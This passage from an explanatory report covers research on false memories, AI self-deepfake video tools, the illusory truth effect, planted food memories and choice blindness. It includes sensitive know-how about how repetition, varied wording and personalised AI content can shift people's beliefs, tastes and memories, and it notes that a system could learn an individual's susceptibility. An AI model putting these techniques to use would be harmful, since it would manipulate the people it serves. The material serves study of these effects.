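People who make a video of themselves know it is fake, whereas the participants who watched doctored clips in experiments did not. That knowledge should protect them for as long as they remember making the video. Requarth suspects this memory could fade while the images remain.

Some evidence for this comes from writing. A week after the task, participants in *The AI Memory Gap* said whether each idea, and each sentence explaining it, had come from them alone or with help from a chatbot. They had the most trouble when they had used AI for only one of the two steps. Their odds of correctly naming the source of an idea were 86% lower when they had thought of it alone but used the chatbot for the sentence than when they had done both steps alone. The odds were 95% lower when they had used the chatbot only for the idea.

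The 86% and 95% figures are drops in the odds of being right, which are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, not drops in accuracy. Someone who would otherwise be right 95% of the time would be right about 73% of the time if their odds fell by 86%, and about 49% of the time if their odds fell by 95%. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

A Sora video is also a mixture of human and AI work, since the user typically supplied an idea and left the rest to the system. The people in this experiment forgot who had contributed to a piece of writing that really existed, and forgetting that a video came from an app is a similar mistake. Believing that the events in the video happened to you is a further mistake, and the writing experiment doesn't show how often people would make it.

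### What people can use in late 2026

Sora has closed, but Google now offers a similar feature, which 9to5Google described as taking a cue from Sora. *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (Sharma, 2026) describes a trial of the feature. By June 2026, Sharma reported, paying subscribers to Google's Gemini assistant could record their face and voice and appear in generated videos. Sharma could tell that the copy was artificial but expected it to fool most acquaintances. According to Google's undated help page, *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, users must be at least 18, and the feature is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

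In July, Google announced in *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) that people could also appear as characters in clips generated in Google Vids, its video editor. Personal avatars in Vids became free for all users in November, according to gen-ai.news' *Anyone can create a personal avatar of themselves in Google Vids* (2026). Users need only a selfie and a short voice recording to create an avatar, which can narrate a video in their place. Google restricts each account to its owner's likeness and adds an invisible watermark to every generated clip. People can use the watermark to check where a clip came from, but it won't remind someone rewatching an old video of herself that the video was generated.

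Consumers can also buy access to interactive virtual places. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use Genie 4, a model that generates worlds with sound and lets people edit them as they explore. Google DeepMind, in *Genie 4*, describes the worlds as photorealistic and says users can start from text or an image. Someone could presumably upload a photograph of their childhood home and walk through rooms the model invented. They might then remember a route through the house as well as a picture of it.

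Researchers have barely begun to study how such products affect people's memories of their own lives. Requarth called the application of false-memory science to self-deepfake apps "uncharted territory". A related system, *MemoryDiorama* (2026), turns people's everyday photographs into moving 3D scenes to help them reminisce. Participants who used it described more sensory detail, but the researchers had no record of the events beyond the photographs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra details were true. They did not test for false memories, but say that someone should.

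A useful test could borrow from the mall studies by asking relatives to identify a few ordinary events that never happened to the participants. Researchers could then show some participants AI-generated videos of themselves in those events, show others a stranger in the same scenes, and give the rest a written description. Half of each group could help write the prompts, to test whether helping to make a fake protects people from its effects. The researchers would have to wait months rather than days, then ask separately whether people remember each event and whether they believe it happened. Based on the earlier experiments, videos of oneself would probably have the largest effect on people who took them for real recordings, and a much smaller effect on people who still remembered asking for them.

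## Repetition makes claims seem true and things seem likeable

Andrew Deutsch had watched his Mount Rushmore clip several times before he briefly seemed to remember the climb. The repetition may have contributed. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, make a thing more likeable, or make an event that never happened feel like a memory, and each effect can occur without the others. If the sunny birthday clip had a caption calling that July the hottest in years and a tune the app picked, the mother might watch it every summer and come to believe the caption without remembering any heat, and to enjoy the tune without believing anything about it. Neither change would explain her memory of sun on the lawn.

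### Belief in repeated claims

The illusory truth effect is the tendency for a statement to seem truer when people encounter it again. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements were repeated each time. One was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Truth ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, but not for the others.

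The effect is reliable but small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, and after correcting for this the average was 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, people would rate a repeated statement as truer than an equally plausible new one roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average was 0.41 in studies of ordinary statements, mostly trivia, but only 0.17 in studies of news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily.

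The effect of repetition also depends on what people are doing when they first see the claim. It averaged 0.42 when they had an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting a statement was, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether it was true. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same pattern with advertising claims. Repetition therefore has the most influence on people who aren't considering whether a claim is true, which probably describes most people scrolling through a feed.

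A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone believes the claim, though. Someone who has never thought about capybaras may answer "probably true" because the sentence sounds familiar, and have no opinion an hour later. But repetition can also affect memory. According to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*, people in a study by Speckmann and Unkelbach came to feel that they had known repeated information before the experiment. This source confusion could make a new claim harder to question, because people rarely check what they think they have always known.

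### Claims that people know to be false

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating false statements made them seem truer even when the statements contradicted things participants knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition works only when people don't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people often go by how familiar a statement feels without consulting what they know.

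*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. It compares two accounts of how people judge a statement. In the knowledge-first account, people search their knowledge and rely on familiarity only if they find nothing, while in the other account familiarity comes first. Both accounts fitted the earlier data about equally well once the knowledge-first account allowed for truths being easier to confirm than falsehoods are to refute.

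The researchers then gave 198 people a mixture of true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd ones. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the absurd ones, and the knowledge-first account fitted much better. A second experiment complicated this finding. Some people read a hint before a statement, such as that helicopters need fuel while gliders don't before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine". The hints made people far more accurate but didn't reliably shrink the effect of repetition.

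Knowledge seems to weaken the effect of repetition without removing it. A small rise from a very low truth rating still leaves a low rating, so these findings don't show that reading an absurd claim twice makes people believe it. Repetition should matter more for claims about one's own childhood, because most people have little firm knowledge to check a plausible story against.

### Ease as a sign of truth

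The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. A sentence is easier to read and understand the second time. In everyday life, statements that are easy to take in are more often true than not, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Statements also seem truer when the print is easy to read, even without repetition. Ye and colleagues note that the effect reversed when researchers taught people to associate ease with falsehood. Psychologists explain liking similarly, proposing that people treat the ease of taking something in as a sign that they like it.

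A rival account, referential theory, attributes the effect to links between ideas. Most people don't connect a sailor with a secretary, but a sentence about both creates a link, and repeating the sentence strengthens it. On this view, a statement seems true because its parts fit together in memory, and the feeling of ease is a by-product. The two accounts are hard to separate because they usually predict the same results. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which analyses how quickly people answer, suggests that repetition has several effects at once: people read repeated statements faster, lean towards answering "true", and gather support for that answer more quickly.

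*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* disputes that the effect is an error. Its formal model shows that trusting a statement more when it is repeated makes people's beliefs more accurate if the source is usually truthful but sometimes makes mistakes. If a careful friend gives you the same date for a party twice, for example, she is less likely to have misspoken. This is a good reason for people to have the habit, but it doesn't show that the habit helps them in every situation. Automated accounts can repeat false claims with almost no effort. Some experiments also found the effect even after researchers had told participants that the source was unreliable, so people don't always discount repetition when they should.

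### How the gain shrinks

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, people rated those statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

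| Earlier showings | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single earlier showing raised the average rating by 0.62 points. The next eight showings together added 0.52, or about 0.07 each, and the 18 after that added 0.09, or 0.005 each. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of showings adds about the same amount. If so, belief keeps rising with repetition, but the differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were small enough to be due to chance.

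The two analyses included only 51 and 57 of the roughly 150 people who had signed up for each. Participants had also spent about an hour reading trivia in one sitting, which few people do by choice. Fazio, Pillai and Patel used a more lifelike method in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*. They sent 435 people five text messages a day for 15 days, each with a true or false piece of trivia, and then asked them to rate ten statements, some of which had appeared every day and others never.

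The curve again looked logarithmic. Each doubling of the number of times people had seen a statement, counting the final survey, raised its rating by about 0.17 or 0.25 points on a six-point scale, depending on how one reads the paper's description of its model. Going from one viewing to 16 added about 0.7 or 1 point. People rated the true statements 0.93 points higher than the false ones on average, so two weeks of daily messages could close most or all of that gap. But the study used only ten statements, so the figures could easily differ for other material.

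Whether the messages came on consecutive days or several days apart made no clear difference. But the effect may fade after the last repetition. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr tested people immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. They found the effect each time, but it shrank as the delay increased.

### Liking what is familiar

The mere exposure effect is the rise in liking for something after repeated contact with it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued for it in 1968. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on evidence that people rate common words more favourably, are drawn to people they meet often, and prefer familiar music. This evidence alone can't show that exposure causes liking, because people also play the music they already like. Zajonc therefore ran experiments in which he controlled what people saw and how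 often, using invented words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers. People tended to rate the items more favourably the more often they had seen them.

Unlike belief, liking can fall again with further repetition. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises, peaks and then declines. Hassan and Barber report that the peak came at about 62 exposures on average. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. Hassan and Barber also cite a meta-analysis of advertising, in which attitudes improved for only about the first ten exposures and then got worse. People may tire of an advertisement sooner because it lasts longer than a glimpse of a shape and they know it is meant to sell them something.

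The mere exposure effect doesn't always appear. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that didn't find it for faces. The researchers wondered whether people were reluctant to say they disliked someone because of their face. Most experiments also start with unfamiliar things that people feel neutral about, so they provide little evidence about whether repetition can make people like something they already dislike.

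Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Some favour processing fluency, while others think that people are slightly wary of anything new and relax when it proves harmless. Neither idea explains why exposure has a larger effect when a session mixes many different items. Simple versions of both also predict that liking levels off, so something else, such as boredom, must cause the later decline.

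### Imagining the same event again and again

In the studies of belief and liking, people remember statements or pictures they actually saw, but repeated imagining can make people remember actions they never performed. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger showed this in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998). In the first session, people heard simple instructions, such as to break a toothpick. They carried out some, imagined carrying out others and only listened to the rest. In a second session, they imagined performing actions, some of them new, one, three or five times each. Later, the researchers asked them which actions had been part of the first session and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

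The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to say they had performed it in the first, even when the action hadn't come up in the first session. The single-session studies of childhood events mostly measured a small rise in confidence, whereas here people claimed to remember doing something.

A likely reason is that repeated imagining weakens the memory of mental effort, which is one of the cues for source monitoring. By the fifth attempt, picturing the toothpick snapping takes little effort, and the image probably has more detail. That ease would then mislead people about where the image came from, much as ease misleads them about whether a claim is true.

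Breaking a toothpick is a forgettable act, and the participants had performed many like it in the same room, so the result may not extend to whole events. The closest evidence on whole events is Hyman's punch-bowl study, in which reports of false events also rose from one interview to the next. The rise was smaller between the second and third interviews than between the first and second, as with belief, but three interviews are too few to establish how the effect changes with repetition. The interviewers also pressed people for details, so repetition was not the only cause.

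### Varied and personal repetition

An AI system can easily repeat a claim in new words, in different voices and with new pictures. One might expect this to persuade people more than identical repetition, because many sources seem to agree. Pillai and Fazio tested this idea in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* with 718 people and real headlines, including several outlets' versions of a story about cocaine hidden in a shipment of bananas. People saw each repeated headline three times before rating its truth from 1 to 6.

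In the final experiment, new headlines averaged 3.64, compared with 3.81 for headlines that one person had shared three times in the same words and 3.82 for headlines that three people had shared in different words. Two earlier experiments, which varied only the wording or only the number of people, also found no reliable difference between varied and identical repetition.

People were also poor at remembering who had shared what. In the second experiment, they estimated that 1.9 people had shared the headlines from a single source and 2.1 people had shared those from three sources. One account that keeps repeating a claim can therefore seem like more than one person, and can be about as persuasive as three accounts.

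Varying the wording might still help by making the repetition less obvious. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about small loans up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but readers also began to suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which partly cancelled the gain. Pillai and Fazio's experiments don't test whether new wording reduces this suspicion, because three headlines scattered among dozens of others are unlikely to annoy anyone. New pictures or tunes might likewise delay the boredom that makes people like something less.

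The burglary-film experiment suggests that variety may matter more for memories of events than for belief. A person who has met a false detail in a question, a summary and a picture could confuse any of the three with the event itself. But a stolen item in a film is a small detail, and the experiment doesn't show whether variety would help to plant a memory of a whole event.

None of these experiments adapted the repetition to the individual, but people may differ in ways a system could adapt to. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 judgements over 33 days and found that repetition consistently sways some people more than others. Predicting who those people are is harder. Cognitive ability and a preference for analytic thinking made no difference across a series of earlier experiments, although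 *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* argues that many tests have been too unreliable to detect such links. A system that observed someone's reactions for months could perhaps learn how susceptible they are without knowing why.

Researchers could study these effects more cheaply by using language models in place of human participants. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users, showed them a statement in five successive feeds, and then asked them to rate it alongside new ones. Google's small Gemma model rated repeated statements as truer, without a matching rise in its other ratings. Alibaba's Qwen gave repeated statements higher ratings for everything, including interest and importance. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and Meta's Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but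 lower on other qualities. The results of testing a campaign on such simulated users would therefore depend on the model chosen.

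## From a false memory to a changed taste or choice

A false memory can give someone a reason to like or dislike something, whereas repeated exposure can make him like a tune without any reason. If a man believes that egg salad once made him sick, it makes sense for him to avoid it, even though the illness never happened. But for a suggestion to change what he eats, he has to believe the event happened, like the food less because of it, and then turn it down when it is offered. Some people won't take each of these steps, so a suggestion that many people believe may change only a few meals.

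### Sick on strawberry ice cream

In 2005 Daniel Bernstein, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues tested whether a false memory of a childhood illness could put people off fattening food. *The False Memory Diet* (Bernstein, Pernat and Loftus, 2011) describes the method, which takes two sessions a week apart. Students first rate how likely it is that certain events involving food happened to them as children, and how much they like dozens of foods. A week later, they receive a profile that a computer supposedly produced from their answers. Most of its statements would fit almost anyone, such as that they disliked spinach. For some students, the profile also says that a particular food once made them sick. These students recall or imagine the event, write down where they were and who was with them, and then fill in the questionnaires again.

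The researchers call a student a believer if her confidence that the event happened rose and she says she remembers it or believes it did. Most believers in these studies have a false belief but no memory of the event.

*The Consequences of False Memories for Food Preferences and Choices* (Bernstein and Loftus, 2009) reports that, after a false suggestion, up to 40% of students came to believe that strawberry ice cream had made them sick as children. These students said they liked it less and were less willing to eat it at a party than students who had not received the suggestion. The same method failed with chocolate chip cookies. According to *The Psychologist*, the researchers guessed that this was because students liked cookies more and ate them more often. In an unpublished study of potato chips, students readily believed that chips had once made them sick, but showed no sign of avoiding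 them. Someone who has eaten chips hundreds of times without harm has good evidence that they are safe, and believing that they caused one childhood illness hardly changes that.

### Loving asparagus

In *Asparagus, a Love Story*, Laney, Morris and colleagues (2008) tested the pleasant suggestion that students had loved asparagus the first time they tasted it. Their first experiment began with 128 students at the University of California, Irvine. They excluded the 31 who already thought this was probably true, leaving 46 who received the suggestion and 51 who didn't. Confidence that this had happened rose by 2.6 points on an eight-point scale among those who received the suggestion, and by 0.2 among the others.

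Twenty-two of the 46 became believers. They rated their liking for asparagus at 6.1 out of 8 on average, compared with 3.8 in the control group. They were also willing to pay more for it. Fourteen of the controls said they would never buy it, but none of the believers did. A second experiment analysed 73 students at the University of Washington, who rated how appetising asparagus looked in a photograph. Believers rated it 5.1 out of 8, controls 4.0, and students who had rejected the suggestion 2.6.

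These differences are large, but they may not be effects of the suggestion. Laney and colleagues randomly assigned which students received it, but not which students became believers. A student who already likes asparagus has some reason to think she loved it as a child. Several students in the control group reasoned this way, saying that the event could have happened because they liked asparagus now. Liking asparagus may therefore have led students to believe they had loved it as children, as well as the other way round.

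Comparing everyone who received the suggestion with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. In the photograph test, the believers and nonbelievers together averaged about 3.9, almost the same as the controls' 4.0. Laney and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between the whole groups on any measure of liking or intention in either experiment. They took this as a sign that the effect depends on belief, since a mere association between asparagus and love would have affected everyone. But the same pattern would also appear if the suggestion had no effect on liking, and students who already liked asparagus were just more likely to believe it.

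The asparagus experiments give some evidence that the false memory changed people's preferences, and that believers, the people who accepted the false suggestion about their past, didn't simply like asparagus more to begin with. Before the suggestion, believers' ratings of asparagus did not differ reliably from the controls', and in the first experiment only the believers became keener to order it in a restaurant. However, with groups of only about 20 believers, a moderate difference at the start could have gone undetected, and restaurant ratings didn't change reliably in the second experiment. People who readily change their answers about the past after a suggestion may also readily change their answers about what they would like to eat, even if the false memory has no effect on their tastes.

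### An illustration of the selection problem

Suppose that 30% of people who receive a suggestion accept it, and that accepting it lowers their chance of choosing a certain food from 50% to 35%. The average drop among everyone who receives the suggestion is then 30% of 15 percentage points, or 4.5 points.

Now suppose the suggestion changes no one's choice, but people who already dislike the food are more likely to accept the suggestion. The people who accept it could look the same as before.

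| Share who choose the food (illustrative) | The suggestion changes choices | The suggestion only sorts people |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% who accept the suggestion | 35% | 35% |
| The 70% who reject it | 50% | 56.4% |
| Everyone who received it | 45.5% | 50% |
| Control group | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who compares only the people who accepted the suggestion with the control group will find a 15-point difference in both cases. Comparing the whole groups gives the right answer, but an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 points. A difference of that size could still matter commercially, since it would mean 45,000 fewer people choosing the food among a million customers.

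### Eight experiments combined

Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015), in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events*, came closer to the necessary sample size by pooling the original data from eight experiments, including the studies of ice cream, asparagus and egg salad. The pooled data covered 1,369 people, while the largest single experiment had only 300. To combine pleasant and unpleasant suggestions, the researchers reversed the scores for foods that had supposedly made people sick, so that a higher score always meant a shift in the suggested direction.

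| Group | People | Liking (1 to 8) | Intention to eat (1 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 537 | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Suggestion rejected | 437 | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Suggestion believed but not remembered | 336 | 4.99 | 4.59 |
| Suggested event remembered | 59 | 5.59 | 5.11 |
| Everyone who received the suggestion | 832 | 4.61 | 4.21 |

The effect shrinks in the last row, which is a weighted average of the three above it. People who received the suggestion scored only 0.30 points higher for liking than those who didn't, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The difference in intention was 0.19 points and could have been due to chance.

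The result closely matches the multiplication in the illustration. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), Bernstein and colleagues estimated the link between suggestion and belief at 0.24 and between belief and liking at 0.26. Multiplying these gives about 0.06, which is also the overall link they found between suggestion and liking.

They conclude that the suggestion changes liking entirely through belief. The statistics are consistent with this but can't prove it, because nobody assigned beliefs at random and two of the studies, which supplied a large part of the data, didn't measure liking before the suggestion. Still, existing differences between believers and nonbelievers can't alone explain the average rise of 0.30 in liking. If the suggestion affected only the 47% who believed or remembered the event, it must have raised their scores by about 0.63 on average. This group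 scored 0.77 above the controls, so the suggestion could have caused most of that difference. This is a rough estimate, because the average rise was only just statistically significant.

People more often accepted a false suggestion that they had loved a food (61%) than one that a food had made them sick (42%). False memories of happy events may be easier to plant, but the difference could also arise because "loved" is vaguer than "got sick", or because all the suggestions about loving a food concerned asparagus.

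"Believed" also overstates what happened. People who believed the event without remembering it ended up with an average confidence of 4.0, below the scale's midpoint of 4.5. Brewin and Andrews suggest that such results show reduced disbelief rather than positive belief. But a person with no strong preference doesn't need to be sure that egg salad made her sick to choose ham instead.

### What people ate

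Ratings of imaginary meals are weak evidence of what people will actually eat. Scoboria, Mazzoni and Jarry (2008), in *Suggesting childhood food illness results in reduced eating behavior*, told people that they had probably been sick as children after eating spoiled peach yogurt. A week later, they took part in what they thought was a separate marketing study. They rated yogurts and crackers, then could eat as much of them as they liked. Compared with the control group, they rated only peach yogurt lower but ate less yogurt of every flavour. They ate as many crackers as the control group did.

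However, only 11 people received the suggestion, and their belief in the event didn't reliably change. They had also read a fake health report about contaminated peach yogurt, which could have made them wary of yogurt even if they didn't believe it had ever made them ill. The experiment therefore can't show that a false belief about the past was responsible.

Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues (2012), in *Personalized and not general suggestion produces false autobiographical memories and suggestion-consistent behavior*, tested the two messages separately and together. They randomly assigned 122 students to be told they had been sick themselves, to read that many other people had been, to get both messages, or to get neither. A week or a month later, different staff who knew nothing about the suggestion ran the taste test.

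Students who were told that they had been sick themselves ate less peach yogurt, by about half a standard deviation after adjusting for their total yogurt intake. The effect was about as large after a month as after a week. The report about other people had no detectable effect, even though students who read only that report also imagined being sick. This study is the best evidence for the whole chain because it compared randomly assigned groups, measured real eating and hid the connection between the sessions from students. Its main weakness is that only 125 of the 335 eligible students completed every session.

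Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, followed people for longer. They told 120 first-year students at Maastricht University in the Netherlands that egg salad had made them sick as children, and told 60 others nothing about it. Soon afterwards, a caterer brought in sandwiches with five fillings while the students listened to a fake explanation of the study. Four months later, 153 of the 180 students came to a seemingly unrelated taste test that included egg-salad sandwiches.

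Forty-one students came to believe the suggestion, but only three of them reported a memory. In the first session with sandwiches, both the believers and the students who had rejected the suggestion ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group did. Geraerts and colleagues think that being reminded of food poisoning was enough to put people off for a while. If so, a suggestion can change behaviour without any false belief, at least for an hour.

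After four months, believers still ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the controls or the students who had rejected the suggestion. The belief may have had a lasting effect, or students who had never much liked egg salad may have been more willing to believe that it once made them ill. The paper doesn't compare everyone who received the suggestion with the control group at four months. It also excludes from its comparisons 18 students who received the suggestion but counted as neither believers nor nonbelievers.

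In 2013 the journal *Memory* retracted a 2008 paper by Elke Geraerts, separate from the egg-salad study, because of data errors that a Maastricht committee had found to be unintentional, according to Retraction Watch's *Bad memory repressed sexual abuse memory paper retracted for data inconsistencies* (2013). The retraction is another reason for a different laboratory to repeat the four-month test.

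### Belief or memory

Results are mixed on whether people have to remember the false event, or only believe it happened, for it to affect them. In the 2012 yogurt experiment, students who reported a memory ate about 22 grams of peach yogurt, compared with 38 grams in the control group. Students who only believed the event happened ate about as much as the controls. But only 11 students reported a memory, and in the pooled data, people who remembered the event did not differ reliably from those who only believed it.

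Wang, Otgaar and colleagues (2019), in *The Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Beliefs on Food Preferences*, tried to separate the effects of belief and memory. They told 161 people that egg salad had made them sick and guided them through imagining it, and 66 then reported a memory of it. The researchers told a random half of the 66 that the event was invented, so that some would keep the images but stop believing it had happened. People who ended up believing in the event liked egg salad and boiled eggs less than people who didn't. Having a memory made no clear difference, and neither belief nor memory reliably affected whether people would order egg salad on toast.

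Wang and colleagues acknowledge that participants sorted themselves into these groups. The researchers compared people by whether they still believed the event had happened, not by whether they had been told the truth, and so lost much of the benefit of random assignment. On balance, belief seems to be enough to change what people say they like. A memory might still help keep the event in mind weeks later, when people are offered the food, but testing this would require a larger experiment.

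### Playing along with the researchers

Participants who guess the purpose of an experiment may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a serious worry here because students say how much they like asparagus just after reading that they loved it.

To keep participants from guessing the real purpose, the researchers said they were studying food and personality and hid the key item among dozens of others. In one study they also planted hints that the real topic was childhood obesity, and most participants believed this. Students who cared most about making a good impression were no more likely than others to accept the asparagus suggestion, and in the first experiment their confidence rose less.

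Bernstein and Loftus add that participants who were trying to please the researchers would have accepted the cookie suggestion too. This argument is weaker, since even those students might not be willing to say they dislike their favourite cookie. The disguised taste tests are more convincing because few participants connected the sessions. Only two people in the 2012 yogurt study did, and the researchers excluded them. In the egg-salad study, none of the students made the connection after four months.

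Demand effects therefore probably don't explain all the results, but the evidence is narrow. Most participants were students of about 20, and a few overlapping teams ran nearly all the experiments. The potato chip study shows that at least one disappointing result stayed out of the journals. Repeat experiments are rare throughout false memory research. *Open science practices in the false memory literature* counted 15 among 388 publications from 2015 to 2023.

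### Products and places in advertisements

The food researchers planted their suggestions with a fake computer profile, but an ordinary advertisement can do something similar. In 2002 Kathryn Braun, Rhiannon Ellis and Loftus showed people an advertisement that invited them to picture visiting a Disney park as a child and shaking hands with Mickey Mouse. It made them more confident that they had met him. Some may have met him, and the advertisement could have reminded them, so the researchers made another version with Bugs Bunny, a Warner Bros. character who would not have been there. That version also made people more confident that they had met Bugs.

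That experiment was mainly about memory. In 2008 Shari Berkowitz and colleagues studied what a false memory might lead to, by suggesting to students that Disney's dog Pluto had unpleasantly licked their ear when they were children. Those who accepted the suggestion were willing to pay less for a Pluto souvenir. As with asparagus, we can't tell how many of them had disliked Pluto all along.

Product displays can also mislead people about what a product does. In experiments published in 2006, Ann Schlosser let some people handle a virtual camera, while others saw still pictures and text. The interactive version helped people remember the camera's real features, but it also led more of them to remember features it didn't have. Schlosser's explanation is that interaction produces vivid mental images, which people later confuse with what they saw. A shopper could then buy a camera for a function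 she imagined, even though what she wants from a camera hasn't changed.

In a 2011 study, Priyali Rajagopal and Nicole Montgomery tested students' responses to an invented popcorn product with a well-known brand name. Some students read a plain advertisement, some read one full of sensory detail, and others ate popcorn that they thought was the new product. A week later, students who had read the vivid advertisement were about as likely to say they had tried the popcorn as those who had eaten some. They also liked it about as much and held their opinions about as firmly. The effect was weaker when the popcorn had an unfamiliar brand name. People who know a brand may well have eaten something like the new product, so a memory of trying it seems plausible.

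The popcorn result matters because people normally trust their own experience more than an advertisement. If they mistake what an advertisement showed for their own experience, they may stop discounting it as a sales pitch.

Seeing yourself with a product can make you like it without giving you a false memory. In 2011 Sun Joo Ahn and Jeremy Bailenson found that people had a better opinion of an invented soft-drink brand, and were more inclined to buy it, after seeing a digital image of themselves promoting it than after seeing a stranger do so. Participants presumably knew they had never promoted the drink. They may have paid more attention to the brand or connected it with themselves. A personal avatar in an advertisement could work the same way, even if its owner is never confused about what happened.

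These studies mostly measured opinions and intentions, and the food experiments suggest that intentions are harder to shift. Similarly, a deepfake of a Dutch politician worsened people's opinion of him but had little effect on their opinion of his party.

### Choices people never made

People can also be wrong about what they chose earlier. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually explained why they had chosen the swapped face, sometimes mentioning features that their original choice didn't have. The researchers called this choice blindness.

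In 2014 Johansson and colleagues reported that the mistake can affect later choices. People who missed a swap and then saw the same pair again were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it more highly. This is probably because people work out what they like partly from what they think they have chosen. The false belief may be only a few minutes old and doesn't involve a childhood event.

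The selection problem arises here too. When people hardly care which face they get, they are probably more likely to miss a swap, and also more likely to change their minds without one. So some of the reversals could reflect weak preferences rather than new ones.

Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found stronger evidence in a study of political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of these changes. When they rated the issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had shifted towards the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

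The researchers asked one group only to confirm their answers, and another group also to give arguments for them. The shift was considerably larger in the second group. Participants didn't choose which group to join, so weak opinions alone are unlikely to explain the difference. People seem to have partly persuaded themselves by arguing for a view they had never expressed.

An ordinary record-keeping error could have a similar effect. Suppose the mother's app wrongly lists the sunny clip as the copy she decided to keep, and asks what she likes about it. She might notice the error, since she thought about that decision more than people think about two strangers' faces. If she doesn't, she will probably come up with a reason, such as the light on the lawn, and she may actually prefer that copy the next time she chooses.

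## Warnings, labels and correction

If the mother discovers that her app listed the wrong copy, she can fix the entry in seconds, but she may still prefer the sunny clip. She may also stop believing that the day was sunny and still picture sunshine on the grass when she thinks of the party. Correcting her belief may therefore leave her recollection or her attitude unchanged. How well a correction works also depends on whether it comes before she sees the false material, while she is looking at it, just before she tries to remember the party, or after she has formed a false memory.

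### Warnings in advance

Higham and colleagues (2017) suggest that early warnings help because they can let people notice an error as soon as they meet it. At that point people have only one version of the event in memory, so they can't yet confuse two. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) describes a 1980 experiment in which the misinformation effect almost disappeared when the misleading account of a car accident came from the driver's lawyer.

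General warnings seem to do much less. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people who had read invented news stories about COVID-19, such as one claiming that coffee drinkers were less likely to become severely ill. Before reading the stories, some saw a poster saying that not all news stories are accurate and urging them to think before sharing. The poster made no reliable difference to what they remembered or believed, at the time or a week later. People who know that an account comes from the driver's lawyer know what to doubt, but a poster about news in general doesn't tell them that, and most people already know that some news is false.

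### Labels on the material itself

A label on a video helps later only if the viewer remembers it along with the video. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, a study of labelled real and fake videos of President Biden, reports that viewers often did remember, correctly identifying the source of 93.8% of the statements from deepfakes and 84.2% of those from real videos. They mistook real videos for fake more often than the reverse. Someone rewatching a family clip would have to remember its label for years.

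People can also remember a label and still use what they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky studied deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or moral wrongs in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. According to a summary by the AI company OwnYourAI, many of the 673 participants in three experiments relied on the video to judge guilt despite a warning that it was fake. Some may have doubted the warning. Others may have used a video they doubted because they knew little else about the accused.

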